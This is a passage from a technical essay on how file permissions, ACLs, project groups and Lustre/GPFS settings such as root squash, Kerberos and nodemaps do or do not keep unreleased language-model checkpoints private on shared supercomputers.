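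A closed project directory protects only what is inside it. LUMI's login nodes have a temporary directory, `/local/tmp`, that everyone on the node shares. If a researcher copies a checkpoint there, only the permissions on the copy prevent other users from reading it.

Whether this protection is adequate depends on the data. UCR HPCC's default for users' directories in lab storage lets the rest of the lab read them, which the centre calls "reasonably safe". On the same page, it says that umask and permission bits are "inadequate" for data in P3 and P4, the two most sensitive classes in the University of California's security policy, IS-3. It sends people who have such data to a separate guide. This is fairly strong evidence against relying on ordinary permissions for everything, because the centre uses them daily and had just tightened them. Someone would still have to decide which class unreleased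 language model weights belong to before applying this guidance to them.

### The project group as the real boundary

When a machine blocks outsiders by default, access to a file depends mainly on who belongs to the project group. At NERSC, the project's principal investigator (the researcher responsible for it), the investigator's deputies and the project managers choose the members and add them through a web page. They don't need to show that a new member has any use for a particular file.

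A team can limit access to some of its members by making a smaller group. NERSC gives the example of two users, elvis and jimi, who want to share data without letting the rest of their project see it. Their principal investigator creates a group called `ejdata` with only the two of them, and they assign their files to that group. A training team could do the same for the five people who handle the weights. The team would have one more group to maintain but would not have to change anything about the training.

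Without such a group, Anna can't use the permission bits to share a checkpoint with just one colleague from another project, because none of the three sets matches that one person. She can ask for a new group, use an access control list where the centre allows it, or open the file to everyone. For sharing with users in other labs, UCR HPCC suggests letting outsiders pass through the user's directory without being able to list it, as Clara can in the 711 row of the table above. The files inside must then be readable by everyone, so anyone else who learns the path can read them too.

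People can also put files in the wrong project. On ALICE, the University of Leicester's cluster, users have a separate scratch directory for each project, which the project's other members can read. At login, a standard shortcut points to the first available directory. The university warns users with several projects to choose the right directory. If one of them starts a training job from the shortcut without checking, an unrelated team may be able to read the checkpoints, and the colleagues who need them may not.

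Keeping a file private within a project is harder than keeping it private from outsiders. At NERSC, the principal investigator can use a web tool to change the owner of files in the project's shared directories, or make all of them readable by the group. NSC allows principal investigators and their deputies to access any data in the project directory, though not in members' home directories. CEA's *Data spaces* describes a similar arrangement at the French atomic energy commission's computing centre, where each user has an individual space within a project but the group owns it. These rules make sense for research data that must outlast a student's contract, but they also let a principal investigator override permissions of 600 on model weights in project space.

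### Which group a new file gets

A closed group protects a file only if the file belongs to that group. By default, a new file takes its creator's primary group. Centres set a flag called setgid on shared directories so that new files take the directory's group and new subdirectories inherit the flag. In a listing, the flag appears as an `s` in place of the group's `x`, as in `drwxrws---`.

In CSC's example, a user named maijam creates a directory in the project's space without the flag and puts a file in it. The file's permissions, 660, let its group read and write it, but the file belongs to the group `maijam`, whose only member is maijam, so colleagues can't open it. After she sets the flag, the next file she creates there belongs to the project's group, but the old one still belongs to `maijam`. CSC adds that many tools and installation scripts change these permissions, so they can remove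 the flag without anyone intending it.

At CSC, then, a missing flag makes files too private. Lucia's users are likely to notice a missing flag even sooner, because Cenaero gives groups that aren't projects a quota of about 16 kilobytes on project and scratch storage. Writing a checkpoint under one of those groups will fail almost at once with a message that the disk quota is full.

The same mistake could have the opposite effect on the Geneva cluster. According to *Some directory permission seem to change on their own*, its users all have one of two main groups, depending on whether their account is older or newer. If a file takes its creator's main group, even a umask of 0027, a cautious choice elsewhere, would let most of the cluster's users read it. The administrators deal with this by forcing home and scratch directories to 700 and creating a special group when people ask to share. Anyone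 who copies a umask recommendation from one centre to another should first check which users share a main group.

The Jean Zay documentation also advises users on what group members may do with a file once it belongs to the right group. With umask 0027, colleagues can read new files but not change them, which the documentation calls annoying for people who work in a common directory. It recommends umask 007 instead. This doesn't affect secrecy, because the same people can read the files, but it adds the risk that any group member could overwrite a checkpoint.

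Only a file's owner or root can change its permission bits, but any group member who can read the file can also copy it. The copy belongs to the person who made it, sits in whatever directory they chose, and normally gets its permissions partly from their umask. The permissions Anna sets on her own directory therefore protect the original but not Ben's copy.

### People who leave, and people who are hard to count

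Centres say much more about adding members to project groups than about removing them. NERSC's guide explains who manages a group but sets no deadline for removing members who have left. The University of Leicester deletes people's home directories three months after they leave, but its storage guide has no matching rule for project groups. A visiting researcher can also finish working on a model without leaving the university, and then nothing at the centre would prompt anyone to remove them, so the principal investigator has to remember to do it.

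If only group members can enter a project directory, removing someone from the group blocks them at the directory, so they can't reach even the files they created and still own. The change may not take effect immediately, because Linux checks the groups attached to the running program, which are normally set at login. A session that was already open can keep its old access until it ends.

Removing someone from the project group works badly as a way to revoke access to checkpoints in personal scratch space. If Anna leaves the project but keeps her account, she still owns `/scratch/anna` and everything her jobs wrote there. She can read the weights for as long as the files and the account exist, regardless of her group membership, and her former colleagues depend on her to keep the directory open to them. A team can prevent this by having its jobs write to the project's directory from the start.

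It is also difficult for outsiders to tell how many people such a group contains on a real training project. The papers on BLOOM and Apertus list many authors, but some of them may not have had accounts on the machine, and the group may have included people who are not listed. LUMI shows every user the names and project numbers of all the others, so anyone with an account there could count the members of a project. A principal investigator who wanted to know how many people can read the weights could start with the same count, then ask how many of them still work on the model.

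## How access control lists go wrong, and what centres do about it

Counting the members of a project group underestimates how many people can read its files if someone has added an access control list (ACL). An ACL is an extra list on a file or directory that grants rights to particular users or groups. Anna could use one to share a checkpoint with just one colleague from another project, which permission bits didn't allow. Where the filesystem supports ACLs, a file's owner can add one without asking an administrator, and the people given access don't appear in the project's membership lists.

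Access control lists on Linux follow a draft standard that was never finished. *POSIX Access Control Lists on Linux* (Grünbacher, 2003) reports that the working group behind the standard lost its sponsorship in January 1998, but that Linux and several other Unix-like systems adopted all or part of the draft. Grünbacher helped write the Linux version. People still call these lists POSIX ACLs, after the family of standards that the draft would have extended.

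### Named entries and the mask

Suppose Anna asks researchers at another university to run benchmarks on the unfinished model. Their accounts are in a group called `bench`. The checkpoint `weights.pt` has permissions 640, so Anna's project group, `lm70`, can read it and outsiders can't. Anna adds an entry for `bench`, and the command `getfacl` then lists five entries:

```
user::rw-          # Anna, who owns the file
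group::r--         # lm70, the file's own group
group:bench:r--    # the group that Anna added
mask::r--          # the most that any group or named user can have
other::---         # everyone else
```

The mask appears automatically with the first named entry, so Anna got one without asking for it. It limits the rights of every named user and every group, including the file's own group. It doesn't affect the owner or the entry for everyone else.

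When a program tries to open the file, Linux uses the entry that most closely matches the program's user, checking the owner first, then named users, groups and everyone else (Grünbacher, *acl(5)*, 2002). If the user belongs to several of the listed groups, only one needs to grant the request, provided the mask also allows it. If none of them does, Linux refuses access even if the entry for everyone else would allow it, just as with permission bits.

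The mask exists for programs that use only the nine permission bits. When such a program sets a file to 600, only the owner should have access, but `bench` would keep its access if the change didn't affect named entries. The designers therefore made the three group bits show and set the mask, rather than the rights of the file's own group, on files with named entries.

When the benchmarks are finished, Anna runs `chmod 600` on the checkpoint. This empties the mask, so neither `lm70` nor `bench` can read the file, but the list still has an entry for `bench`. Three weeks later Ben, who is in `lm70`, needs the checkpoint, so Anna runs `chmod 640`. On a file without an access control list, that would give read access to `lm70` and no other group. Here it restores read permission in the mask, so `bench` can read the weights again.

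| What Anna does | What a directory listing shows | `lm70` | `bench` |
|---|---|---|---|
| adds `bench` | `-rw-r-----+` | can read | can read |
| `chmod 600` | `-rw-------+` | no access | no access |
| `chmod 640` | `-rw-r-----+` | can read | can read |

The only hint in the listing is the plus sign, which means that the file has an ACL. Grünbacher demonstrates the same effect with a user called Joe, who loses write access through one `chmod` and regains it through the next. Grünbacher calls this preservation of permissions an important feature, and it is useful to someone who has set up a complicated list. But `chmod` only suspends a named group's access. To end it, Anna has to delete the entry with `setfacl --remove g:bench`.

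Editing the list can also restore access by accident. Livermore Computing, the supercomputing centre at a US nuclear weapons laboratory, warns that `setfacl` normally recalculates the mask each time, so that it allows every permission granted on the list. If Anna leaves the file at 600 and then adds an entry for Clara, the new mask gives access to Clara, `lm70` and `bench`. Removing an entry can have the same effect. In Livermore's tutorial, deleting the entry for a user called david widens the mask and restores a permission that it had been blocking for a group called developers. The `-n` option leaves the mask unchanged, but the centre strongly recommends not relying on the mask at all.

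The same tutorial wrongly states at one point that the file's own group gets whatever the mask allows, even if the group's entry is empty. Under the rules in *acl(5)*, the group gets only what its entry and the mask both allow, as a later example in the tutorial correctly shows. Staff at a major computing centre made this mistake, so doctoral students probably can too.

### Default entries replace the umask

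A directory can have a second list, called a default ACL, which new files inherit. It replaces the umask for everything anyone creates there from then on, but it doesn't change existing files or who can enter the directory.

Suppose Anna gets tired of adding `bench` to each checkpoint and puts this default list on the run's directory:

```
default:user::rwx
default:group::r-x
default:group:bench:r-x
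default:mask::r-x
default:other::---
```

PyTorch creates checkpoint files with mode 0666. Linux copies the default list to the new file and removes any permissions not in that mode, in this case execute, so both groups can read the checkpoint. They could still read it if Anna's umask were 0077, the strictest of the common values, because Linux ignores the umask when the directory has a default list. Programs that create private temporary files are an exception because they use mode 0600, which leaves the list's mask empty. The inherited entries then have no effect until somebody loosens the file's permissions with `chmod`.

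The last line of the list is easy to get wrong. If Anna specifies only the entry for `bench`, Linux fills in the others from the directory's own permissions. On a world-readable directory (755), the last line becomes `default:other::r-x`. Anna's umask of 0027 used to give her checkpoints mode 640, but once she adds the group, everyone who can get through the directories above can read her new checkpoints. This follows from the rules Grünbacher describes, and it matters at centres like Riverside and Virginia Tech, which tightened the umask but left older directories as they were. A default ACL on one of those directories can override the new umask for files created inside it.

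New subdirectories inherit their parent's default ACL, so when a run creates a directory for each checkpoint, each one gets the same ACL. Livermore Computing advises against default ACLs in directories that many people share, because a group member who doesn't know about the ACL may give outsiders access by creating a file there.

### NFSv4 lists on GPFS

GPFS supports a second kind of ACL, which comes from version 4 of NFS, a common protocol for sharing files over a network. A new GPFS filesystem accepts both kinds by default, according to IBM's *NFS V4 ACL administration*. NFSv4 lists resemble those in Microsoft Windows. They can contain entries that deny access, and the order of the entries matters. Debian's *nfs4 acl* calls deny entries confusing and recommends avoiding them.

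NFSv4 lists have no mask, so Anna's two commands have a different result. According to IBM's *mmchfileset command*, `chmod` by default adjusts a POSIX ACL but replaces an NFSv4 ACL with plain permission bits. Setting the file to 600 therefore deletes the entry for `bench`, and setting it to 640 later lets in only `lm70`. This is better for secrecy, but people at the other university can lose their access because somebody in the project tidied up the permissions.

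Centres can change this behaviour, for example with a setting that makes `chmod` fail, so that people can alter access only by editing the list. *Changing filesystem from -k all to -k nfs4 with mmchfs* (Losen, 2022) describes a trial of this setting at the University of Virginia, where `rsync -a`, a common way to copy large directories, printed errors because it tries to preserve permissions.

Losen's main finding was that both kinds of list can exist side by side. The university had millions of files with POSIX ACLs when it switched the filesystem to accept only NFSv4 ones, which it needed for sharing files with Windows computers. The existing lists didn't change, and new files created in directories with a POSIX default list still got POSIX lists. The usual command for viewing a list displayed all of them in NFSv4 format, and only a special option showed which kind a file really had. On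 a filesystem like this, the same `chmod 600` might revoke an outside group's access to one checkpoint but only suspend its access to another.

Inheritance also works differently in NFSv4, which has no separate default list. Each entry carries flags that determine whether new files or subdirectories inherit it. In *Unexpected permissions with ACLs*, a thread on a mailing list for GPFS users, Talamo describes adding an entry at the Paul Scherrer Institut in Switzerland that should have applied only to new subdirectories, but new files were created with permissions 000. In the same thread, Dietrich (2023) points to a setting, available since version 5.1.3, that controls how inherited lists and the umask interact. By default, GPFS ignores the umask when a file inherits a list, so files can be more accessible than a user with a strict umask intended, much as on Lustre.

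Talamo's mistake made files too private, but inheritance can also go wrong without any user error. In a support notice, IBM reports a potential security leak or loss of access affecting files that Windows-style (SMB) clients create in folders with inherited ACLs. Version 5.2.3.2 fixes the problem.

### Copying, moving and opening directories

People often use a recursive `chmod`, which changes everything below a directory, when a colleague can't open a file and nobody knows which directory is blocking access. If Anna runs `chmod -R g+rX` on the run's directory to help Ben, she gives `lm70` read access throughout. She also raises the mask on every file with a POSIX ACL, so if she had closed forty old checkpoints to `bench` with `chmod 600`, the command reopens them to `bench`. With NFSv4 lists and IBM's default setting, the same command would erase the lists instead.

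Moving a file keeps its ACL. If Anna moves `weights.pt` to a directory for release candidates, the entry for `bench` goes with it. An ordinary copy leaves the old list behind but picks up the default list of the directory it lands in, which can add new readers. Orlitzky (2012) ran into this while administering websites. A default entry should have let the web server read and change new files, but the server could only read files copied into the directory, because `cp` had carried over the original's group bits and they became the mask. Orlitzky considered this a bug and wanted the server to have full access, but for a checkpoint, even read access is too much.

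Copying a file without its ACL can let more people read it. Suppose Anna wants Ben to be able to read a checkpoint, but not the rest of `lm70`. She removes all permissions from the ACL entry for the file's group and adds an entry that lets Ben read the file. The mask must allow reading for Ben's entry to work, so the listing shows `-rw-r-----+`, which looks like 640. If a tool copies the nine permission bits but not the ACL, and the copy belongs to `lm70`, the copy's mode is 640 and the whole project can read it. Livermore Computing says that it doesn't broadly support preserving ACLs through `tar`, `rsync`, `scp` and similar tools. Grünbacher described a related fault in old NFS clients, which checked only the permission bits and could let group members read cached copies of files that the ACL denied them, though he considered the situation rare. Creating a small Unix group for the people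 who handle the weights avoids the problem, because the permission bits can then restrict access to those people without an ACL.

To share one file, Anna may also have to give access to the directories above it. In Livermore's example, a user called sam lets an outsider, alice, read and enter the two directories above a file. This also lets alice list both directories and open anything in them that everyone is allowed to read.

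Once Anna lets Clara through her closed top directory, `/scratch/anna`, to fetch one file, Clara can read every checkpoint with loose permissions in the directories she can enter. Giving Clara only the execute permission hides the file names, but this protection is as weak as mode 711. It's safer for Anna to remove everyone else's access to the files before she lets Clara through.

### A count from TeraGrid

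It's hard to say how often these mistakes happen, because files with overly open permissions cause no errors. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (Shen, 2023) gives the example of the bank Capital One, which found a breach affecting more than 100 million people four months after the initial misconfiguration.

In *A Distributed File System for a Wide-Area High Performance Computing Infrastructure*, Walker (2010) examined the scratch directories of 1,964 supercomputer users at the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) and found that one had given a group read and write access. The users were on TeraGrid, a network of publicly funded US research machines. Walker was designing a filesystem that would let people reach their own files from several sites, and wanted to know whether it had to support sharing.

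It is tempting to use this in the earlier calculation, where 50 people each had an invented 2% chance of leaving a checkpoint open. With one in 1,964 instead, the chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - \left(\frac{1963}{1964}\right)^{50} \approx 0.025,$$

or 2.5% instead of 64%. But Walker was measuring something else. TACC's default umask was 077, which made every new directory private, and Walker chose the cluster for that reason, since any sharing there had to be deliberate. The count therefore shows how many people chose to share with a group. It can't show how many files lie open by accident on a machine where the default is 022. Walker also reports only group read and write access, so a directory that others could read but not change wouldn't necessarily appear in the result, and doesn't mention ACLs.

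The data are also old, possibly some years older than the paper, since the TeraGrid surveys that Walker cites date from 2004 and 2005. All the files in the cluster's scratch space came to about 864 GB, less than two fifths the size of one full BLOOM checkpoint. Most of the cluster's users presumably ran their own simulations and had little reason to share scratch files, whereas a team training a language model has to share them.

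The count is evidence that people leave defaults alone. At TACC this kept almost all the directories private. If people elsewhere are equally passive, a default umask of 022 will leave almost all of their new files readable by everyone who can reach them. This partly supports the view that ordinary permissions suffice, because a centre can apparently keep most directories private with one line in a settings file. A strict default doesn't help much with a training team, though, because its members will loosen it as soon as it gets in their way.

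### Livermore closes directories afterwards

Livermore Computing enforces limits on access instead of relying only on defaults. In a September 2020 bulletin, it announced that it monitors the permissions on a long list of shared directories, including users' directories on Lustre (Livermore Computing, 2020). If it finds one that everyone can enter, it removes that access. In the bulletin's example, the scratch directory of a user called lee1001 goes from `drwxr-xr-x` to `drwxr-x---`. Home directories have a stricter rule: only the owner may have any access.

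A project that needs an open directory can request an exemption through a form. The centre also suggests other ways to share, such as a group workspace. The policy causes users fairly little inconvenience, because those who never open their directories to everyone won't notice it.

These checks would have caught the student's open directory, but other users could have read the checkpoints until the next check ran. The bulletin doesn't specify how often that happens. Closing the directory also doesn't affect copies already made.

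Livermore Computing doesn't mention ACLs in the bulletin, and the change in its example wouldn't affect them. Removing everyone else's permissions leaves named entries and the mask unchanged, so `bench` could still read Anna's checkpoint. Checking ACLs automatically is harder, because an entry for an outside group may be intentional. Shen describes a research tool called Bazz that compares people's access with their group memberships and flags the exceptions. It might well flag `bench` on Anna's files, but it could also flag legitimate collaborators, so someone would have to know which access was intended.

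### Lincoln Laboratory prevents the change

Grünbacher's 2003 paper ended with a list of things POSIX ACLs couldn't do, such as stop a file's owner from changing its permissions. An administrator therefore couldn't prevent users from creating files that others could read. Lincoln Laboratory's modified operating system largely prevents this.

The laboratory added a setting called the security mask, or smask, to Linux. Prout and colleagues compare it to a umask of 007, except that it also applies to `chmod` and ordinary users can't turn it off. If a student runs `chmod 777` on a checkpoint, the file's permissions will be 770 at most.

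The remaining group permissions are safe only if the groups themselves are safe. Each user's default group therefore contains only that user, which prevents Geneva's problem with shared main groups. Any sharing has to go through the approved project groups. Root owns the top level of each home directory, so users can't open that to others either.

The laboratory also doesn't let users add an ACL entry for a group they don't belong to, so Anna couldn't add `bench` to a checkpoint. She would need an approved group that contained both her and the people running the benchmarks, and a steward would have to answer for its members. The mask would still work as before, so a later `chmod 640` could revive a forgotten entry, but the entry would be for a group that the laboratory knew about and that Anna had belonged to when she added it.

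Opening a parent directory also becomes less dangerous, because users can't make files readable by everyone. If Anna opened a directory to share one checkpoint with Clara, Clara wouldn't find others there with permissions 644.

The laboratory also hides each user's running programs and queued jobs from other users, because a job's name, command or working directory may contain private information. This makes it harder for outsiders to learn what to look for.

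Centres could also separate users by giving data and users security labels that the system enforces. Prout and colleagues think this suits machines with a few well-defined levels or projects, but say it doesn't scale to thousands of users and groups. They add that Seagate no longer sells a storage product of this kind.

### What the stricter rules cost and what they miss

The laboratory's staff have to create every project group, and Prout and colleagues expect some users to complain about the bureaucracy. A centre that wanted to copy the arrangement would also have to apply the laboratory's changes to the Linux kernel, and presumably reapply them whenever it updated the system. The code is public. Lustre used to read the umask in a non-standard way that bypassed the smask, but it has included the laboratory's fix since version 2.7.0.

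Centres with GPFS may find it harder. In *New Fileset Attribute to Ignore Special Owning Group and Everyone Permissions* (IBM Ideas, 2022), a GPFS user asked for an option to ignore the permission bits for the group and for everyone else, so that only the ACL would count. The user's reason was that file owners can use `chmod` to grant more access than a project's administrators want. IBM replied in November 2023 that it didn't plan to add the option in the foreseeable future.

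Even at Lincoln Laboratory, some support staff who aren't full administrators need an exemption because they install software and datasets for everyone. Prout and colleagues mention that these staff publish AI models this way too. A tool called `smask_relax` starts a session in which they can make files readable by everyone, and the usual limit returns when they leave it. The arrangement is sensible, but during a session nothing stops them from making the wrong model readable by every user on the machine.

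Prout and colleagues also list leaks that remain. Users can still see the names of one another's files in shared temporary directories, so a checkpoint there could reveal that a model exists even if nobody else can open it. The controls also don't cover abstract Unix sockets, which connect programs on the same computer, or direct InfiniBand connections, which connect programs over the fast network. Neither gives access to a file by itself, so a program that could already read the weights would have to send them.

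The rules don't stop someone who belongs to two projects from deliberately sharing files between them. If Ben is in `lm70` and also in a chemistry group, he can copy a checkpoint and assign the copy to the chemistry group. The laboratory has approved both groups, and each group's steward has approved Ben.

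## What administrators and intruders with root access can read

Lincoln Laboratory's limits on sharing apply to ordinary accounts. Root can normally read Anna's checkpoint regardless of its permission bits or access control list. But a supercomputer's storage servers, login nodes and compute nodes are separate computers, each with its own root account. What a root account can read depends on its computer and on what the storage servers allow that computer to do.

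### Who has root, and on which machines

Four kinds of people may have some of this access, although at a small centre one person may do several of the jobs.

| Who | What they usually control | Can they read Anna's checkpoint if its permissions are 600? |
|---|---|---|
| Storage administrators | root on the storage servers | yes |
| System administrators | root on login and compute nodes | yes, unless the storage servers restrict those nodes |
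| Support staff | ordinary accounts with a few extra rights | usually not |
| Vendor engineers | whatever the centre grants them for a repair | depends on the repair |

Storage administrators are the hardest to exclude. According to the current Lustre operations manual, every filesystem must have a group of machines with unrestricted access, because the servers need it. Someone with root access to one of Capstor's 80 data servers might find only parts of a large checkpoint on its disks, because each server holds only pieces of files. But whoever runs one of these servers normally runs them all, and can also mount the filesystem on a machine with unrestricted access and read the whole checkpoint.

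Support staff need much less access than root gives. At Lincoln Laboratory, staff who help users with failed jobs can run `seepid`, a tool Prout and colleagues wrote to let a short list of people see everyone's running programs. It might show them a checkpoint's path, but it doesn't let them open the file.

Centres can also divide administrators' powers. *Secure Namespace Isolation* (Ihara, 2023) separates system administrators from security administrators and from those who look after a single tenant, one of several organisations sharing the storage. Since version 2.16, Lustre has had roles for this, which a centre assigns to groups of client machines. According to *Lustre Nodemap Update* (Vef and Buisson, 2025), one role covers changing files' owners and permissions and another covers disk quotas, so a centre can allow quota management from a particular machine without allowing changes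 to owners and permissions.

Vendor engineers may also see parts of a model. The paper on training Apertus has one co-author from NVIDIA and three from HPE, whose hardware Alps runs on. Coles and colleagues describe working closely with industry partners to trace a slowdown to the network software, but don't say what accounts the partners had. Engineers can do much of this work with logs and test programs, but they sometimes need a crash dump, a copy of a node's memory from the moment it failed. A dump from a training node could contain pieces of the model.

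The centre's rules may forbid staff from opening files they have the access to open, and a log might show that someone did. Lustre can record clients' access to files in a log called the Changelog. Recording is on by default for each group of clients, but nothing is recorded until the centre activates the Changelog. The log covers requests from clients, so an administrator who read the disks directly on a storage server would presumably leave no entry. Someone with root access to the machine that keeps the log could also erase the record, unless the centre sends copies somewhere that person can't reach.

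### How a Lustre server knows who is asking

When Anna's job opens a file, the client sends her user number to the metadata server, which compares it with the file's owner and permissions. By default, Lustre connections use a setting called `null`, under which nothing proves that the number is genuine. According to the Lustre manual, this setting "means no security".

John Hammond, who worked on Lustre at Intel, told HPCwire in 2016 that "Lustre assumes that if a client could connect, it would connect." Centres traditionally ran Lustre on isolated networks in locked rooms, with their own staff in charge of every client. On these clients, the operating system puts the user number on each request, and an ordinary user can't change it. But root can start a program as any user, so root on a client can send requests under any user's number.

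The metadata server normally looks up a user's groups itself, so root on a client can't just claim to belong to `lm70`. But root can still get the group's access by acting as Ben, who is a member.

Kerberos, a login system that many universities already use, has a central server that checks each user's identity and issues a ticket valid for a limited time. With Kerberos switched on, Lustre requires a valid ticket before it accepts requests in that user's name. Root on a node that Anna has never used doesn't have her ticket and can't act as her. But a node that runs her job needs the ticket, and root there could use it too. The largest Apertus run used 4,096 GPUs, four to a node, in jobs of up to 48 hours, so under Kerberos a usable ticket would have had to be available on 1,024 nodes for up to two days at a time.

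Each client machine also has its own Kerberos key. To save work, a centre can instead install the same key on all of them, but the Lustre manual warns that a break-in at one client then makes every client insecure.

Shared keys are simpler to set up. The centre gives each authorised machine a secret key file, and a machine without one can't mount the filesystem. The key can also be tied to a group of machines, so a computer in one group can't pose as a member of another. But shared keys identify machines, not users, so someone with root access on an authorised machine can still act as anyone who has an account there.

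Both methods can also encrypt traffic between clients and servers, which slows it down. HPCwire reported tests from 2015 in which Kerberos authentication alone had little effect on speed, but encryption reduced it to between 500 and 700 MB per second. At that speed, a 2.3 TB checkpoint would take about an hour to write, compared with 40 seconds on Jean Zay. Processors now encrypt much faster, so a training team would need new measurements, but the current manual still lists full Kerberos encryption as the setting that reduces performance most.

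### Why root squash stops so little

Root squash makes the storage servers treat root on a client as an unprivileged user, usually one called `nobody`. Suppose an intruder has root on a compute node and tries to open Anna's checkpoint, which has permissions 600. The server treats the request as coming from `nobody` and refuses it. But if the intruder then runs a program as Anna, the server allows the request because Anna owns the file. The Lustre manual states that root squash "does not prevent users from accessing files owned by other users."

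Root squash does protect files and directories that belong to root. At Lincoln Laboratory, for example, root owns the top level of each home directory, so an intruder who had taken over a compute node couldn't use that node's root account to open those directories to everyone. The intruder could still read what was inside by acting as each user in turn.

Raimbach, an IT manager at the Oxford e-Research Centre, described the problem in *Multicluster UID Mapping*, a post to a mailing list for GPFS users. One cluster mounts another's filesystem with root squash on, but people who aren't fully trusted sometimes have root on the mounting cluster. Raimbach was satisfied that they couldn't use root's own rights on the files, but he worried that they could pose as ordinary users of the other cluster and read those users' data. Ideally, he wanted to remap all outside users as well as root, except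 for a few he might trust.

Even this partial protection may be off. On Amazon's hosted version of Lustre, new filesystems start without it, according to AWS's *Lustre root squash*. Google's version applies root squash according to a client's network address, and Google Cloud's *IP-based access control* calls these checks "best effort" and tells customers to rely on firewall rules instead. One reason is that a machine may be able to use another machine's address. (Both are commercial services, and a supercomputing centre makes its own choices, but the software is the same and so is the weakness.)

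### Nodemaps and subdirectory mounts

Lustre's answer to Raimbach's problem is the nodemap, a named group of client machines with rules that the storage servers apply to all of them. The servers recognise each machine by a network identifier such as `192.168.7.121@tcp`. Four of the rules matter most here:

- `admin` lets root on these machines act as root on the filesystem;
- `trusted` makes the servers accept user numbers as they arrive, without translating them;
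- `deny_unknown` refuses users who have no translation, who would otherwise become `nobody`;
- `fileset` gives the machines one subdirectory instead of the whole directory tree.

With `admin` off and `trusted` on, the result is ordinary root squash, and root can still act as Anna. Translating user numbers prevents this across groups. OpenSFS (2026), in a presentation to Lustre users, gives an example with two tenants. User numbers on tenant 1's machines run from 0 to 99,999, and on the filesystem they occupy the range from 100,000 to 199,999:

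$$\text{number on the filesystem} = \text{number on the client} + 100{,}000.$$

Suppose Anna belongs to tenant 2, whose range starts at 200,000, and her user number on the filesystem is 201,007. Root on one of tenant 1's machines can act as any user there, but the servers add 100,000 to each user number it sends and accept only numbers below 100,000. To reach Anna's files, root would have to send 101,007, which is over that limit, so the server would refuse the request or treat it as coming from `nobody`. Vef and Buisson say that Lustre 2.17 can do this translation with a single rule and prevents two groups' ranges from overlapping. In older versions, administrators had to keep the ranges apart themselves.

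The subdirectory mount adds a second barrier by making `/tenants/tenant1` appear as the top of the filesystem on Tenant 1's machines. Anna's directory is outside it. The Lustre manual says that together these measures keep tenants from reading or seeing one another's files, even when users have root on their own machines.

Whether the server or the client chooses the subdirectory matters a great deal. On Amazon's service, a user can choose to mount only part of the tree, but AWS's *Mounting specific filesets* warns that nothing stops the same machine from later mounting a different part or the whole filesystem. With a nodemap, the server chooses the subdirectory. While developers were still working on the feature, Hammond told HPCwire that a subdirectory mount isn't secure by itself but becomes useful when combined with authentication and translated user numbers.

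For an intruder with root on a compute node that isn't running Anna's job, the settings compare like this:

| Settings on the storage servers | Reading Anna's checkpoint as root | Reading it as Anna |
|---|---|---|
| no root squash | allowed | allowed |
| root squash | refused | allowed |
| root squash and Kerberos | refused | refused, unless her ticket is on the node |
| nodemap that confines the node to another tenant's directory and numbers | refused | refused |

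The last row depends on the servers identifying the machine correctly. *Changing nodemap membership paradigms* (Buisson, 2025) lists trust in clients' network identifiers as one of the foundations of the design. A centre can justify that trust by controlling the cables and switches, or it can require each machine to authenticate with Kerberos or shared keys. Machines that match no nodemap fall into a default group, so if a centre gives that group broad rights, any machine it forgot to list gets them too.

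A bigger difficulty for supercomputers is that nodemaps separate machines, while most centres let any user's job run on any node. If all the compute nodes belong to one nodemap, someone with root on any of them can act as any user whose files are accessible from that nodemap. Alps is better suited to nodemaps because it has separate platforms. But if CSCS moved a node to another platform without changing its nodemap, the node would have access to the wrong part of the directory tree. Coles and colleagues don't mention nodemaps.

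Lustre 2.17 has a feature designed for this called dynamic nodemaps. A centre could create one for each job, covering only the job's nodes and showing them only that project's directory. By default, a dynamic nodemap can give those nodes fewer rights than the larger group it belongs to, but not more. It exists only in the servers' memory and disappears when they restart. A centre that relied on dynamic nodemaps for secrecy would have to recreate them automatically, because the nodes would presumably have the larger group's access until then.

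The arrangement also works best if each node serves one user at a time. Lincoln Laboratory already schedules jobs this way. Once a user's job starts on a node, only that user's other jobs can join it. A centre that wants to keep mixing users on a node could instead use the containers described in *SELinux MLS on Lustre for enhanced isolation* (Buisson, 2016), each of which mounts Lustre as a separate client with its own credentials. These are stricter than the containers in CSCS's tutorial because the server, rather than the user's settings file, determines which directory each container gets.

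Buisson's 2016 design also uses SELinux, a part of Linux that enforces file labels the files' owners can't override. In his example, everyone in a cancer-research group can read the input data, but only members of a team can read that team's results. A training project could likewise let all its members read the training text but only one team read the checkpoints. The client node enforces the labels, so the storage server has to check that SELinux is running there with the right rules. The node sends a fingerprint of its rules, and the server refuses access if it doesn't match. This catches a badly configured node, but it's weaker against an intruder who controls the node's operating system, which produces the fingerprint.

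### The equivalents on GPFS

According to IBM's *Requirements for administering a GPFS file system*, administrators' commands run on the other machines (nodes) in a GPFS cluster through remote access that needs no password. By default this access uses the root account, although a centre can set up restricted `sudo` scripts instead. Without those scripts, an intruder who became root on the machine that administrators work from could become root on the other nodes too, much as Guo and colleagues warned.

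A centre can limit this by putting its compute nodes in a separate cluster from the storage servers. IBM's *Mounting a remote GPFS file system* explains that the administrators of the two clusters exchange key files, and the storage administrator then authorises the compute cluster to mount particular filesystems. The storage administrator can also turn on root squash, which IBM's *Remote user access to a GPFS file system* describes as a way to refuse root from another cluster while letting regular users in, so it has the same weakness as on Lustre. Root squash is off by default, according to IBM's *mmauth command*, which leaves root's identity unchanged.

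IBM's filesystem has a newer counterpart to the subdirectory mount. Since version 5.1.4, a storage administrator can give another cluster access to only chosen filesets, which are separately managed parts of the directory tree (IBM, *Fileset access control for remote clusters*). The restriction applies to whole clusters, so it can't separate two projects whose jobs run on the same cluster.

How well such restrictions hold against root is less certain. Asked about a cluster with read-only access, the GPFS team said in IBM's *multicluster security* (2017) that GPFS checks individual requests only for whether they come from an authorised cluster, and that root on that cluster might be able to get around the other limits. Fileset restrictions didn't exist yet, so the answer doesn't establish whether root could get around them too. A centre that wants to use them to protect unreleased weights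 should ask IBM first.

At least one IBM customer wanted protection "even for root" and didn't rely on filesets alone. IBM's *REST API should support managing fileset access control for remote mounts* (2023) describes a compute cluster that different groups take turns using. At each handover, the customer planned to change both the filesets and the encryption keys, then reboot the whole cluster to clear whatever the previous group had left in memory. Storage Scale 6.0 has since added the tools the customer asked for. This approach would work for a training team with a block of nodes to itself for three months, but not for a climate centre that interleaves hundreds of users' jobs.

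### Intruders who become root

An intruder may log in with an ordinary user's stolen password and then use a flaw in Linux or another program to become root, a step called privilege escalation. The files the intruder can then read depend on the machine.

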